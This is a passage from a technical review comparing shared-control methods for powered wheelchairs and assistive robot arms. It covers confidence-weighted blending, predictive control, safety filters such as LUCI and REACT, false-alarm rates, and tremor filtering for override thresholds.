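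The recordings suggest why opinions differed. Some of the people who liked the assistance let the robot do most of the moving and steered only enough to select the object. Those who preferred blending often steered against the robot, apparently because it approached the object differently than they would have. Total joystick input can therefore be lower even when the user is fighting the robot in one direction.

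The other study analyzed data from 22 able-bodied participants, who positioned a fork above one of three bites of food using direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy. Blending provided no assistance 69% of the time because the software's confidence in its prediction of the goal was too low. That confidence took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the threshold for assistance. Hindsight optimization helped from the start. It was faster than blending and direct control, needed less joystick input and had a higher success rate. This time participants liked it better than blending, though they still felt less in control.

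Assistance probably mattered more in this task because the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards, came first and was the same for every bite. A wheelchair user has less to gain from assistance where the path splits. Both routes may need the same forward motion, but the user mainly has to choose a direction, and the software's pulls to the left and right cancel when it is unsure.

In the feeding study, the camera sometimes located the food slightly wrongly, and when users tried to adjust the fork, the software kept moving it back to the wrong position. Belief updating cannot fix this, because the software has already identified the right goal but has the wrong position for it. A wheelchair could resist corrections in the same way when docking at a desk whose mapped position is a few centimetres out. Javdani and colleagues suggest detecting such a conflict and reducing the assistance.

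The method also assumes that the user's goal never changes, and neither study asked participants to switch goals midway. The experiments show that help towards several goals can save time and effort, but not how quickly the robot abandons an old goal.

### Entropy-weighted predictive control on a robot arm

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, also include every goal in the cost, but let uncertainty decide how much the goals count. They measure it by entropy, which is zero when the software is certain of one goal and highest when all goals are equally likely. Dividing by the highest possible value gives a number between 0 and 1. The cost, added up over 10 future steps, is:

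entropy × (distance from the user's commanded position)² + (1 − entropy) × sum over goals of (belief × distance from the goal²)

When no limits are active, the autonomy weight is 1 minus the entropy. With squared distances, the goal terms pull towards the belief-weighted average of all the goals. Without an obstacle, this cost has a single minimum, which can lie between two goals, at a point the user doesn't want to reach.

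The table applies the same rule to turn commands in the running example. In one column, the software's list of goals contains only the doorway and the desk. In the other, the list also includes four goals that the software has already ruled out.

| Belief in the doorway | Executed command at full deflection, two goals listed | Executed command at full deflection, six goals listed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +1.00 | +0.39 |
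| 0.80 | +0.64 | +0.06 |
| 0.90 | +0.26 | -0.15 |
| 0.95 | -0.03 | -0.29 |
| 0.99 | -0.37 | -0.44 |

With two goals, a full push succeeds once the belief that the doorway is the goal falls to 0.91, compared with 0.53 when α equals the belief. At the usual 0.2 nats per sample, correcting a belief of 0.95 takes 0.4 seconds instead of 1.5.

With six goals listed, the belief has to fall to about 0.7, and the same correction takes 1.1 seconds. The extra goals raise the maximum possible entropy, so the same doubt between doorway and desk is a smaller fraction of it. Even when those two are exactly tied, the software keeps 61% of the control and pulls towards the wall midway between them. Calculating the entropy only over goals that are still plausible, or capping the autonomy weight, would work better on a wheelchair.

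#### The belief-smoothing factor

Genua and colleagues smooth the belief so that noisy inputs affect it less. At each step, the new belief is 20% of the old one plus 80% of the updated one. (They call this factor α, but it is unrelated to the autonomy weight.)

Smoothing weakens each piece of evidence. If the likelihoods are scaled so that the best-fitting goal has a likelihood of 1, a smoothing factor of 0.2 reduces a sample's shift in the log-odds from 0.2 nats to about 0.16. In the two-goal example, this increases the time to correct a belief of 0.999 from 2.3 to 3.0 seconds. A factor of 0.8 would increase it to 12.5 seconds. With a factor of 0.2, no single sample can shift the log-odds by more than 1.6 nats, which gives some protection against a brief jerk. But smoothing doesn't discount old evidence, so a long approach to the wrong goal still delays the correction.

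#### What the arm experiment tested

Twenty people used a game controller to pick three items from a container in a fixed order. An eye tracker recorded where they looked on the screen, and the software combined this with their joystick input to infer which item they wanted. Genua and colleagues compared their method with two earlier predictive controllers. One assisted towards several goals according to their distance. The other needed to be given the goal in advance and began assisting only near it.

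| Average per item | Entropy-weighted | Goal given in advance | Distance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval time | 4.4 s | 11.2 s | 24.7 s |
| Path length | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Total joystick input | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |

All these differences were significant. The entropy-weighted method was much faster than the controller that knew the goal, probably because it could start helping early in the movement. Participants rated their control about the same with both, at 5.65 and 5.80 out of 7, even though the entropy-weighted method took far more of the control.

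The experiment had no condition without assistance, so it does not show how much the method improves on direct control. Genua and colleagues describe their system as responsive to changes in the operator's intent, but they report no trials in which participants changed goals during a reach. They report that, with eye tracking, the software took an average of 2.6 seconds to reach 90% confidence in a target. A wheelchair moving at 0.5 m/s would cover 1.3 m in that time. Gaze might reveal a correction before the hand moves, but a wheelchair driver also looks at people, obstacles and doorways they do not intend to use.

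### Probabilistic shared control on a simulated wheelchair

Trautman's proposal is the clearest example of a planner that changes sides. The software keeps several safe routes, each with a weight for how safe and efficient it is, and compares them with the user's input before choosing. The following calculation applies his formula to the running example, with the doorway route at -0.5 and the desk route at +0.5. If both routes have variance σ² and the tolerance for disagreement is γ, the plan changes to the desk when:

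user command > (γ + σ²) × ln(weight of doorway route / weight of desk route)

If σ² is 0.01 and γ is 0.09, the autonomy weight within either route is 0.9. Under linear blending, that weight would require a deflection of 6.5, which is impossible.

| Weight of the doorway route | Deflection that changes the route |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.46 |
| 0.999 | 0.69 |

At a weight of 0.95, the executed command jumps from -0.42 to +0.48 as the deflection passes 0.29. The software can steer precisely along each route and still let the user choose the route, whereas a single autonomy weight ties these two decisions together. This is the best argument for optimization-based control on a wheelchair. The weights describe the routes, so they need not grow just because the user has steered towards the doorway for a long time. But at a weight of 0.80, a tremor of 0.2 can change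 the route, so the chair would need a commitment term.

Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, gives an example in which the planner's route changes without new input from the operator. The operator sees a gap closing ahead and steers right, but the software has not yet detected the moving obstacles, so its plan goes through the middle. Once it detects them, the plan switches abruptly to the right. A robot that blends the operator's commands with the planner's then has to swerve, while a robot that kept both routes open is already close to the safe route.

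The method can only choose among routes that the planner treats as possible. In another of Trautman's examples, a startled driver jerks the wheel towards oncoming traffic, and the car ignores the command because there is no safe route that way. The same property is a problem when the hazard isn't real. If a wheelchair's planner treats a door that the user wants to push open as a wall, the method has no route through it to choose, however far the user pushes the joystick.

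These examples are thought experiments. Ezeh and colleagues built a practical version and tested it in the same wheelchair simulator they used for linear blending. Their planner listed the safe combinations of speed and turn that the chair could reach in the next time step. It scored each one for heading, clearance and speed, and executed the one that best combined this score with closeness to the user's command.

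The software also interpreted commands differently depending on the control. It took joystick commands literally, but treated a turn from a head array or a sip-and-puff switch as a range of possible turns, because these devices can indicate only eight directions. It took commands to go straight literally on every device, because when it allowed a range around "straight", the chair turned when the user clearly wanted to go straight.

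| Average collisions | No assistance | Linear blending | Probabilistic shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-and-puff | 29.0 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| Head array | 8.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Like blending, probabilistic control significantly reduced collisions with both input devices. The difference between the two methods is less certain. With sip-and-puff, results varied much more between the 10 participants under blending (±14.1) than under probabilistic control (±3.5), so a few bad drives may account for much of the gap. With the head array, blending had fewer collisions and participants generally preferred it. Ezeh and colleagues suggest that blending was easier to learn because it restricted the chair's motion less.

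In theory, probabilistic control is as safe as its planner, because it executes only commands the planner has approved. The remaining collisions show how much safety depends on the planner. The planner's map divided the floor into squares about as wide as the narrowest clearances, so the planner could misjudge whether the chair would fit.

An earlier comparison by the same group, *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017), also found probabilistic control safer than blending, particularly for novices. Neither result shows how fast the chair yields after a wrong guess. In the simulator study, the planner had no destination of its own that could conflict with the user's.

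### Goal blending on a simulated wheelchair

In the goal-blending system of Jiang and colleagues, the joystick sets how fast a goal 2 m away swings around the chair. When the user lets go, the goal stays where it is. The software adjusts the goal in three steps before the planner drives towards it:

1. It averages the goal's positions over the last second.
2. It moves the result away from nearby obstacles.
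3. It tries slightly different positions, penalising distance from the user's goal with a weight of 1 and changes from the previous adjusted goal with a weight of 10.

The averaging and the weight of 10 both make the wheelchair slower to abandon its last plan. Jiang and colleagues chose the one-second window as a compromise, because a shorter one lets through more noise and a longer one follows changes too slowly.

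To estimate the effect on a correction, suppose full deflection swings the goal by 60 degrees a second, the goal starts 30 degrees to the left, and the chair turns right at +0.2 when the averaged goal is 12 degrees to the right. The goal has to swing 42 degrees, which takes 0.7 seconds, and the averaging adds half a second. The override time is therefore 1.2 seconds at full deflection and 1.7 seconds at 0.6, ignoring the chair's own rotation and the other two adjustments. At a deflection of 0.2 it is 4 seconds, and by then the chair is at the fork.

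The user can stop pushing once the goal is in the right place. Tremor has almost no effect, since a tremor of 0.2 at five cycles a second moves the goal by less than half a degree either way. A spasm is more troublesome, because a full deflection lasting half a second swings the goal by 30 degrees and leaves it there until the user moves it back.

#### How well the chair followed the intended path

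As their measure of responsiveness, Jiang and colleagues used the Hausdorff distance between the driven path and the one marked on the floor:

h(A, B) = max over points a on the driven path of (min over points b on the marked path of the distance from a to b)

The measure is the largest distance from any point on the driven path to the nearest point on the marked path. A lower value means a more responsive chair. A chair that yields late usually travels further from the intended path, so the measure reflects override time indirectly. But it depends only on where the chair went, so a chair that follows the path perfectly and then fails to enter the doorway would still score zero.

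The 20 students drove through a doorway in two simulated scenes, following a marked path that the software had no information about. In the open scene, the path turned well before the doorway. In the cluttered scene, it turned just in front of the doorway, and two pedestrians stood still nearby. The comparison system, policy blending, used the same sensors and path planner, with the efficiency weights of Urdiales and colleagues.

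| Scene | Responsiveness (Hausdorff distance) | Time spent steering and travel time | Average number of times participants backed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Similar | Similar | Not reported |
| Cluttered | Goal blending better (p ≤ 0.05) | Goal blending better (p ≤ 0.05) | 2.29 with policy blending, 0.12 with goal blending |

In the cluttered scene, policy blending classified the turn in front of the doorway as unsafe and effectively discarded the user's command. Almost all participants failed to get through on their first attempt. With goal blending, the same command moved the goal, and the planner searched for a safe way to reach it. On average, participants agreed that goal blending was responsive and disagreed that policy blending was.

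This is the most direct wheelchair evidence that where the user's and software's inputs are combined affects how well a chair follows a correction. It comes from a simulator study of students who had no reported difficulty using the controller. The software had no destination of its own, so the conflict was over a safe path, not a wrong goal. The trial of the CoNav Chair, a physical wheelchair with an optimization-based planner, did not test wrong goals either, because users chose the destination before setting off.

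Goal blending also requires fairly frequent steering. Jiang and colleagues suggest that placing the goal further away might reduce this effort but could make the chair less responsive. For a user who tires quickly, that trade-off may matter more than a few tenths of a second in override time.

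## Safeguarding filters: immediate control until a false alarm

A safeguarding filter changes only the commands it classifies as unsafe, so in open space the user can change direction at once, whereas a chair that smooths or weighs every command delays some corrections even in an empty room. But if the filter detects an obstacle that isn't there, pushing harder towards it has no effect.

### The smallest change that keeps the chair safe

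A filter executes the safe command closest to the one the user gave:

minimize (executed command − user command)²

subject to: the executed command is in the safe set

The safe set contains every command that the filter accepts at that moment. The filter changes the user's command as little as possible, so it leaves a command in the set unchanged. Its cost function has no term for a goal, so the software never pulls the chair towards a guessed destination.

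Engineers often define the safe set with a control barrier function, a number that measures how far the chair is from danger and must not fall below zero. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that filters typically enforce these functions through minimal-deviation quadratic programs, which have the form above. For a chair driving straight at a wall, the number can be the remaining distance, and the filter limits how fast it may shrink:

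speed ≤ γ × distance to the wall

With γ at 0.5 per second, a chair can travel at 0.5 m/s until it is 1 m from the wall, but only at 0.25 m/s when it is 0.5 m away.

Other filters check whether the chair could still carry out a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, after obeying the user. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such designs by their filter-inactive sets, the situations in which each one leaves the command unchanged. This comparison is useful for wheelchairs too, because two filters can prevent the same collisions while interfering by different amounts. With gentle braking at 0.4 m/s², a chair moving at 0.5 m/s does not need to start braking until it is 0.31 m from the wall. It covers the distance from 1 m to 0.31 m in 1.4 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds under the barrier rule. The user keeps full control for longer, but the chair then slows more sharply.

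People may prefer a filter that makes small, smooth changes to their actions. *Safety with Agency* (2025) tested one in car racing, and drivers reported more agency, comfort and satisfaction than with a conventional filter. But wheelchair users are close to furniture much more of the time than racing drivers are close to a crash, so a filter that starts early would interfere more often in a wheelchair.

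### Changing direction in open space

In the running example, the filter makes no guess about the doorway, so the user has no autonomy command of -0.5 to overcome. A deflection of 0.2 produces a turn of +0.2, and the override time is zero. Unlike with confidence-weighted arbitration, how long the user has been heading for the doorway makes no difference.

The user also gets no help with steering. Tremors reach the motors in full, and a spasm that pushes the stick fully to the right turns the chair fully to the right. A driver who veers while trying to go straight will keep veering until something is in the way. But a spasm in the joystick arm cannot switch off the protection, because the filter has no disagreement threshold to exceed.

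A wheelchair responds immediately only if the filter receives the user's command directly. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* places its filter after the user's commands have been blended with a robot arm's own. In a wheelchair with the same layout, the user would still have to exceed the blend's break-even deflection to correct a wrong guess, and the filter would only prevent collisions.

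### Slowing the chair or steering it

Some filters only reduce speed. Fischer, Shi and Cui describe a safety assistant that slows the wheelchair, stops it if necessary and does not change commands where there are no obstacles. They studied how it supports people with hemianopsia, the loss of half the visual field, who are often not allowed to drive powered wheelchairs for safety reasons.

Other filters also steer. The maker of the QUORRA X5, a commercial wheelchair launched in Europe in September 2026, says the chair brakes for obstacles, steers around them and stops when the way ahead is impassable. These claims come from a press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *QUORRA X5 Makes Its Global Debut at REHACARE International 2026 in Germany* (2026), which gives no test results.

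At the fork, turn commands between -0.2 and +0.2 lead into the wall. If the filter only slows the chair, the user must still deflect the stick by 0.2 to reach the desk. A filter that redirects the chair to the nearest safe turn would raise a push of 0.05 to +0.2, so even a very weak user could choose the desk. But when the stick is near its centre, a small tremor could change the chosen side several times a second.

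A false alarm is also more serious when the filter can steer the chair as well as slow it. If the filter wrongly detects an obstacle in front of the desk, one that only slows the chair will stop it facing the desk, while one that steers may turn it towards the doorway because that way is clear. The user then ends up in the wrong place, just as if the software had guessed the wrong goal.

### LUCI's direction zones

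Loke and colleagues explain that LUCI, which never steers the chair, divides the possible joystick directions into eight zones and sorts its sensor data into the same zones. Each zone has one limit for forward or backward speed and one for turning, for 16 in all. A limit is the largest command that LUCI will pass on to the chair.

If the limit straight ahead is 25 on a scale from 0 to 100, a user who pushes to 20 gets 20, while a user who pushes to 60 or 100 gets 25. If the limit is zero, the chair does not move in that direction, although the user can still leave through another zone. If the zones are equal, each covers 45 degrees, so one small false obstacle can block a wide range of headings.

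The sensors detect obstacles up to 3.5 m in front of the chair, 2 m to the sides and 1 m behind, according to the makers' safety report in Mobility Management. LUCI's response also depends on what the sensors find:

- **Uncertain ground.** LUCI checks the ground about 2.5 m away and slows the chair to walking speed if it cannot make the surface out. Shiny floors can trigger this. The user loses some speed but can still go where they want, so this kind of false alarm needs no correction.
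- **Missing or corrupt sensor data.** LUCI stops the chair and alerts the user, as Mobility Management explains, even if the way is clear.
- **A detected obstacle.** LUCI slows the chair and usually stops it before contact. In tests with more than 275 attempted collisions per wheelchair model, it always slowed the chair before it hit a detected stationary object, and stopped it completely in about 95% of cases.

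LUCI's makers also tested what happens when a user keeps trying to drive after the stop. In their "swish test", which Mobility Management describes, the tester moves the joystick around aggressively and tries to hit the obstacle. LUCI prevented contact in about 90% of cases, and the rest were minor scrapes. That is a good result when the obstacle is real, but it also means that working the joystick is unlikely to get a user past a false obstacle or let them touch a real one on purpose.

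A false alarm at high speed can also be unpleasant. LUCI's makers say it can stop a chair travelling at 6 to 6.5 mph (about 10 km/h) in less than 6 feet (1.8 m). This implies an average deceleration of at least 2 m/s², more than three times the upper end of the 0.4 to 0.6 m/s² recommended for autonomous wheelchairs. According to Mobility Management, LUCI does not apply emergency braking, which could tip the chair or throw the occupant out.

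### REACT, step by step

Loke and colleagues designed REACT to steer the chair towards a clearer heading when LUCI would otherwise slow it heavily. The algorithm predicts neither the user's goal nor the chair's future path. At each of its 40 updates a second, it works as follows:

1. **Split the command.** REACT converts the user's command into a heading and a magnitude from 0 to 100.
2. **Look up the limit.** It takes LUCI's current limit for that heading.
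3. **Average the limit.** It averages the last ten limits, which cover a quarter of a second, so that one noisy reading does not trigger it.
4. **Decide whether to engage.** REACT engages only if the user's command exceeds the average and the average is no higher than an engagement threshold. Otherwise the user's command goes to LUCI unchanged, and LUCI may still slow the chair. The threshold varies with speed, so REACT engages sooner when the chair is moving fast.
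5. **List the alternatives.** It considers 21 headings spread evenly over a 120-degree cone centred on the user's heading, which places them 6 degrees apart.
6. **Score them.** A heading scores higher if its limit is high and if it is close to the user's heading.
7. **Execute the best one.** The chair takes the heading with the highest score, at either the user's magnitude or that heading's limit, whichever is lower. REACT therefore never asks for more speed than the user did.

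The score, with the angle in radians, is:

score = 1.25 × limit − 50 × angle from the user's heading

Loke and colleagues describe a score that rewards closeness to the user's heading. This requires subtracting the angle term, but the published formula adds it.

These weights favour safety over alignment. The limit can add up to 125 points, while the largest possible turn, 60 degrees, subtracts only 52. Each degree of turn cancels out a 0.7-point rise in the limit, so REACT will turn the chair 30 degrees away from the user's heading if doing so raises the limit by more than 21 points. Loke and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the redirection more aggressive.

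The averaging delays REACT when it engages but barely delays it when it lets go. If the engagement threshold is 50 and the limit ahead drops from 100 to 10, the average falls below 50 after six updates, or 0.15 seconds. When the obstacle disappears and the limit returns to 100, the average recovers slowly, but the scores use the latest limits. REACT therefore selects the user's own heading at the next update, and the chair follows it again almost immediately. A momentary false alarm hardly affects the user, but one caused by a shiny cabinet is more serious because it lasts as long as the user keeps facing the cabinet.

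### Driving up to a desk on purpose

Suppose the user in the running example has reached the desk and wants to press the footplate against it to steady the chair before transferring to another seat. LUCI ignores obstacles above the chair's power base so that users can pull in under open tables, but this desk has a solid front panel, which LUCI detects.

The user pushes straight ahead at 60. The limit is 10 straight ahead, 40 to the front left, where there is a cabinet, and 80 to the front right, where the desk ends. These limits and the engagement threshold of 50 are invented.

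With LUCI alone, the chair moves forward at 10, however hard the user pushes. As the gap closes, the speed limit falls to zero and the chair stops short of the desk, so the override time is infinite.

REACT looks for another heading because the user's command of 60 exceeds the limit of 10 and the limit is below the engagement threshold. If each zone covers 45 degrees, the nearest candidates in the neighbouring zones are 24 degrees away.

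| Heading | Limit | Score | Executed magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 10 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 24 degrees left | 40 | 29.1 | 40 |
| 24 degrees right | 80 | 79.1 | 60 |

The chair turns 24 degrees to the right and drives past the end of the desk at the full 60. LUCI alone would at least have left it facing the correct direction.

Pushing left, the natural correction, does not work either. If the user pushes 24 degrees to the left at 60, the command exceeds that zone's limit of 40, so REACT stays engaged. The user's heading now scores 50, but the heading to the right, 48 degrees away, still scores 58, so the chair goes right.

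A gentler push works better. The command to the left is within its limit at 40 or less and passes through unchanged, and the command straight ahead does the same at 10 or less. In linear blending, by contrast, a harder push always has more effect. Few users would discover by themselves that they should push more gently, and someone whose sip-and-puff switch sends every command at a fixed strength cannot do so.

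Very small commands may not move the chair. *A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments* (2026), which used a LUCI-equipped chair from the same product family as the one in the REACT trial, mentions a deadzone, a range of joystick commands too small to produce motion. If LUCI's limit falls within the deadzone, the chair stands still even though LUCI permits some movement. That project switched off LUCI's safety layer so that only the project's own algorithms avoided obstacles. This also makes results easier to interpret, since it can be hard to tell which of two active layers changed a command.

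Redirection is mostly a problem at corners, posts and the ends of furniture. If the chair faces the middle of a wide desk, the limits on both sides might be 20. Turning 24 degrees would then score 4.1 and going straight ahead 12.5, so REACT would keep the user's heading. The chair would creep forward and stop, as it does with LUCI alone.

### Results from REACT's case studies

Loke and colleagues compared driving without assistance, with LUCI, and with LUCI and REACT together, on tasks such as weaving between obstacles, entering a lift and climbing ramps. They counted collisions, drop-offs and emergency stops by the experimenters as safety incidents. The counts cover three of the four drivers, because the fourth completed only one driving visit after the study chair could not meet his seating needs. The percentages in the table give the share of trials without an incident.

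| Driver | No assistance | LUCI | LUCI with REACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALS, joystick | 3 (94%) | 3 (94%) | 2 (94%) |
| Spinal cord injury, sip-and-puff | 16 (72%) | 9 (83%) | 3 (92%) |
| Cerebral palsy and impaired vision, joystick | 33 (55%) | 4 (85%) | 7 (80%) |

Redirection seems to have helped the sip-and-puff driver most. Clinicians' scores of his driving also rose, from 84 out of 100 without assistance to 89 with LUCI and 96 with REACT. A likely reason is that his control offers only four fixed commands, which makes small steering adjustments difficult. REACT makes some of those adjustments for him, which a filter that only slows the chair can't do.

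The man with cerebral palsy got nearly all of his benefit from LUCI. The difference between 4 and 7 incidents is too small to show that REACT made his driving less safe, and he rated his comfort with REACT at 7 out of 7 in his last two driving visits. But when he tried different settings at the end of the study, he preferred a less aggressive one because the smaller redirections made the chair easier to use. He also rated LUCI and REACT together lowest for how often he would do such tasks in his own surroundings (35 out of 100, compared with 41 for both other conditions). Loke and colleagues suggest that unexpected changes of heading disoriented him because of his poor vision; someone who cannot see an obstacle cannot easily tell a helpful redirection from a mistake.

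Practice may have contributed to the gains, because the conditions came in order of increasing assistance in each participant's first driving visit. Their order was random after that.

The study provides little evidence about false alarms, since a chair that stopped too readily would still have a low incident count. The tasks included docking beside a bed for a transfer, but the published results on how people used their controls combine docking with other precision tasks, such as driving through doorways. They do not show whether LUCI or REACT hindered users.

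### How often filters intervene without need

LUCI's makers do not appear to have updated their own 2021 estimate of a false-positive rate of about 4%. Mobility Management's *LUCI Safety Report* (2021) gives the results behind the estimate for four wheelchair models, which add up as follows:

| Setting | Situations tested | Unexpected overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a mock home | 64 | 0 |
| Outside the home, including a mall | 152 | 4 (2.6%) |
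| Entering or leaving a van | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Total | 232 | 9 (3.9%) |

The average combines settings with very different false-alarm rates. A return trip by van involves getting in twice and getting out twice, so at these rates a user would need slightly more than one unexpected override per trip, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only 16 tests. False alarms could also still occur in the home, since 64 tests without one are compatible with a true rate of almost 5%.

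The makers' figure also leaves out overrides that the testers expected, such as those many of the models needed to turn into position inside the van. By the same logic, a user who presses the button to push a door open would not add to the 4%. The false-positive rate could therefore greatly understate how often a user has to override LUCI in a day.

Another way to estimate unnecessary interventions is to record people who need no help and calculate when the assistance would have stepped in. Zolotas and Demiris (2021), in *Disentangled Sequence Clustering for Human Intention Inference*, did this with eight healthy, experienced drivers on a robotic wheelchair. The drivers steered it manually along random routes in three environments and had no collisions, so Zolotas and Demiris treated every intervention as wrong. They compared three ways of predicting where the chair would go next. One assumed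 it would keep its current speed and rate of turn. The other two were neural networks trained on recorded joystick commands and laser distance readings.

Assuming constant speed and turning led to significantly more wrong interventions than either network in all three environments. This makes sense, because a skilled driver may head straight for a wall and turn at the last moment, while projecting the current motion predicts a collision. One network did better than the other, but the difference was significant in only one environment.

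However, a learned prediction makes the filter depend again on a model of what the user is likely to do, and a model trained on healthy drivers may predict badly for someone with spasms. The test also replayed old recordings, so the drivers could not react to the interventions. In real use, one unwanted stop might lead to a hurried push and then another stop.

The same method is practical for anyone tuning a chair. A skilled driver drives the user's daily routes with the filter switched off, and the filter software then runs on the recording. If the routes include deliberate contact, such as docking and pushing doors, the test would show how often the filter blocks ordinary activities as well as how often it reacts to obstacles that don't exist.

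### Do filters respect the user most?

Safeguarding filters give the user immediate control over the choice of destination. The user can head for the doorway, the desk or somewhere that no software has listed, and can change their mind at any time without extra effort. The other three kinds of arbitration do not allow this while the software is steering for the wrong goal.

When the user wants to touch an obstacle, a filter can yield the least of the four methods. Suppose the software commands a stop in front of a desk, but the user wants to touch it. Under linear blending with α = 0.5, the chair still moves at half the speed the user requests and reaches the desk. Under a filter with a speed limit of zero, it doesn't move. Optimization-based control has the same problem if it treats the desk as a hard limit, and so does any blend with a safety layer behind it. This is a serious weakness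 because docking, pushing a door and bracing the chair for a transfer are everyday needs. LUCI's override button and REACT's separate off switch exist partly for this reason.

Designers can build in exceptions for common cases. LUCI's makers, for example, made it ignore obstacles above the power base. Mobility Management reports that after feedback from users, they also tuned it to get close to things at the sides, even if it sometimes lightly scrapes the armrest. Each exception is a guess, made in advance for everyone, about what users want. It also removes some protection, since LUCI does not detect a wall shelf or a handrail that sticks out at the side.

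A more general remedy would be to lower the speed limit near walls and furniture to a crawl instead of to zero. At 0.1 m/s, the chair has a twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 0.5 m/s, so an impact would probably do little damage, and the user could dock or push open a light door without pressing a button. The limit would still have to reach zero at drop-offs. People nearby are harder to protect, because LUCI's side sensors detect a person's leg but not their toes, and even a slow wheelchair can crush a foot.

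## Setting an override threshold that tremor does not trip

With linear blending, confidence-weighted arbitration or optimization-based control, a user can push the stick as far as it goes while the chair keeps steering toward the wrong place. Designers often guard against this with an override threshold, a level of disagreement or force at which the software returns control to the user. It works if the user's corrections cross the threshold and their involuntary movements do not. This is fairly easy to achieve for someone with a fast tremor and a strong arm, but much harder for someone who is weak and whose involuntary movements are slow.

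### The involuntary movements to expect

Tremor is the easiest involuntary movement to recognise because it is rhythmic. The frequencies below come from three clinical papers: *Systematic clinical approach for diagnosing upper limb tremor* (van de Wardt, van der Stouwe and colleagues, 2020), *Pathophysiology of Cerebellar Tremor* and *Tremor Syndromes*.

| Type of tremor | Frequency | When it appears or grows | Source |
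|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's | 4–7 Hz | Mostly at rest; grows with mental effort | van de Wardt and colleagues |
| Essential | 4–12 Hz | When holding a posture or moving | *Pathophysiology of Cerebellar Tremor* |
| Intention | Under 5 Hz | Grows as the hand nears its target | van de Wardt and colleagues |
| Holmes (after damage to the brainstem or nearby areas) | 3–4 Hz | At rest, and more strongly in action | *Tremor Syndromes* |
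| Dystonic | Jerky, irregular | Can grow when holding a posture | van de Wardt and colleagues |

A Parkinson's tremor may grow just when the user needs to correct the chair, because noticing that the chair is going the wrong way takes mental effort. Many people with Parkinson's also shake while holding a posture, but in 81% of them a voluntary movement quiets the tremor for a second or two. For these users, a sudden drop in joystick shaking could help identify a deliberate push. Intention tremor, by contrast, is worst at the end of a deliberate push.

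Slower involuntary movements are harder to recognise. *Psychometric properties of upper limb kinematics during functional tasks* defines dystonia as sustained or intermittent muscle contractions that cause abnormal movements or postures, so a dystonic arm could hold the joystick to one side for seconds. *Protocol*, a plan for a trial of dynamic seating in dystonic cerebral palsy, notes that attempts to move often trigger these movements, and that frustration and distress make them worse. Trying to correct the chair can therefore set off an involuntary movement, and if the chair ignores the correction, the user's frustration may make another more likely.

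Fatigue and posture can shift the stick's resting position. If a slumped user rests the stick at 0.2 to the right, a threshold of 0.3 is 0.1 away on that side and 0.5 away on the other. The chair then yields too easily to corrections to the right and not easily enough to corrections to the left.

Jolts from door sills and kerbs can also move the user's hand on the joystick. They are brief, and an accelerometer on the chair detects them as they happen, so the software can ignore conflicting joystick input until they pass.

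### What joystick recordings show

*Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics* contains joystick recordings from 12 wheelchair users who each drove a tight course four times. The strongest frequency in their signals ranged from 0.6 to 2.3 Hz. Most of them had no significant tremor, so these figures mainly describe ordinary steering. The two highest readings, 3.4 and 4.7 Hz, came from two student nurses without disabilities who had never driven a powered chair. The researchers attributed these readings to nerves, so a fast joystick signal is not proof of a medical tremor.

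Two of the wheelchair users also drove at home for three days. Each figure is the median over stretches of driving that lasted at least 30 seconds.

| Driver | Test course | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral palsy | 1.1–2.0 Hz | 4.8 Hz | 4.5 Hz | 2.2 Hz |
| Stroke | 1.1–1.3 Hz | 3.0 Hz | 2.9 Hz | 4.8 Hz |

The driver with the stroke felt unwell on the third day and had trouble manoeuvring behind the house. The researchers thought it more likely that illness had increased the tremor, but they could not rule out that the difficult manoeuvring had produced movements that looked like tremor. Either way, someone who tuned a chair using only the test course would have expected much slower movements than these drivers made at home.

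These measurements don't require a special joystick. The researchers shook a joystick at 16 different frequencies and compared its standard output, sampled 50 times a second, with readings from an accelerometer in the handle. Frequency analysis of the two signals agreed to within 0.4 Hz in 14 of the 16 cases. Counting changes of direction was less reliable and gave 2.5 Hz for one 4.9 Hz tremor.

### The price of filtering

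A low-pass filter shrinks fast movements and lets slow ones through. For the simplest kind, a first-order filter, two formulas describe the benefit and the cost:

share of a tremor that remains = 1 / √(1 + (tremor frequency / cut-off frequency)²)

time to reach 90% of a sudden push = 0.37 / cut-off frequency

| Cut-off | 3 Hz tremor | 5 Hz tremor | 8 Hz tremor | Time to 90% | Distance at 0.5 m/s |
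|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz | 55% | 37% | 24% | 0.18 s | 9 cm |
| 1 Hz | 32% | 20% | 12% | 0.37 s | 18 cm |
| 0.5 Hz | 16% | 10% | 6% | 0.73 s | 37 cm |

*Tremor-Suppression Orthoses for the Upper Limb* cites studies in which the voluntary movements of most daily activities lie below 2 Hz, so 2 Hz is a reasonable starting cut-off for the filter. A 0.5 Hz cut-off removes much more tremor but also weakens steering movements. At 1.2 Hz, a typical frequency on the test course, the 0.5 Hz filter leaves only 38% of a movement, while the 2 Hz filter leaves 86%.

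The delay affects weak users most. With a threshold of 0.3 and a 0.5 Hz filter, a full push crosses the threshold after 0.11 seconds. A push of 0.33 takes 0.76 seconds, because the filtered signal has to rise almost to its final value before it crosses.

The filter's position also matters. Commercial chairs offer a tremor damping setting, which Sunrise Medical's *Simple Programming Adjustments for Power Wheelchair Success* (2025) describes as a decrease in joystick sensitivity. According to an adjustment guide on ManualsLib, higher levels delay both acceleration and deceleration, so a heavily damped chair also stops more slowly. A designer can avoid this by filtering only the copy of the signal that the override uses. The motors then receive the user's command without delay after the handover, but the tremor also reaches them.

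### Adding a threshold and a dwell time

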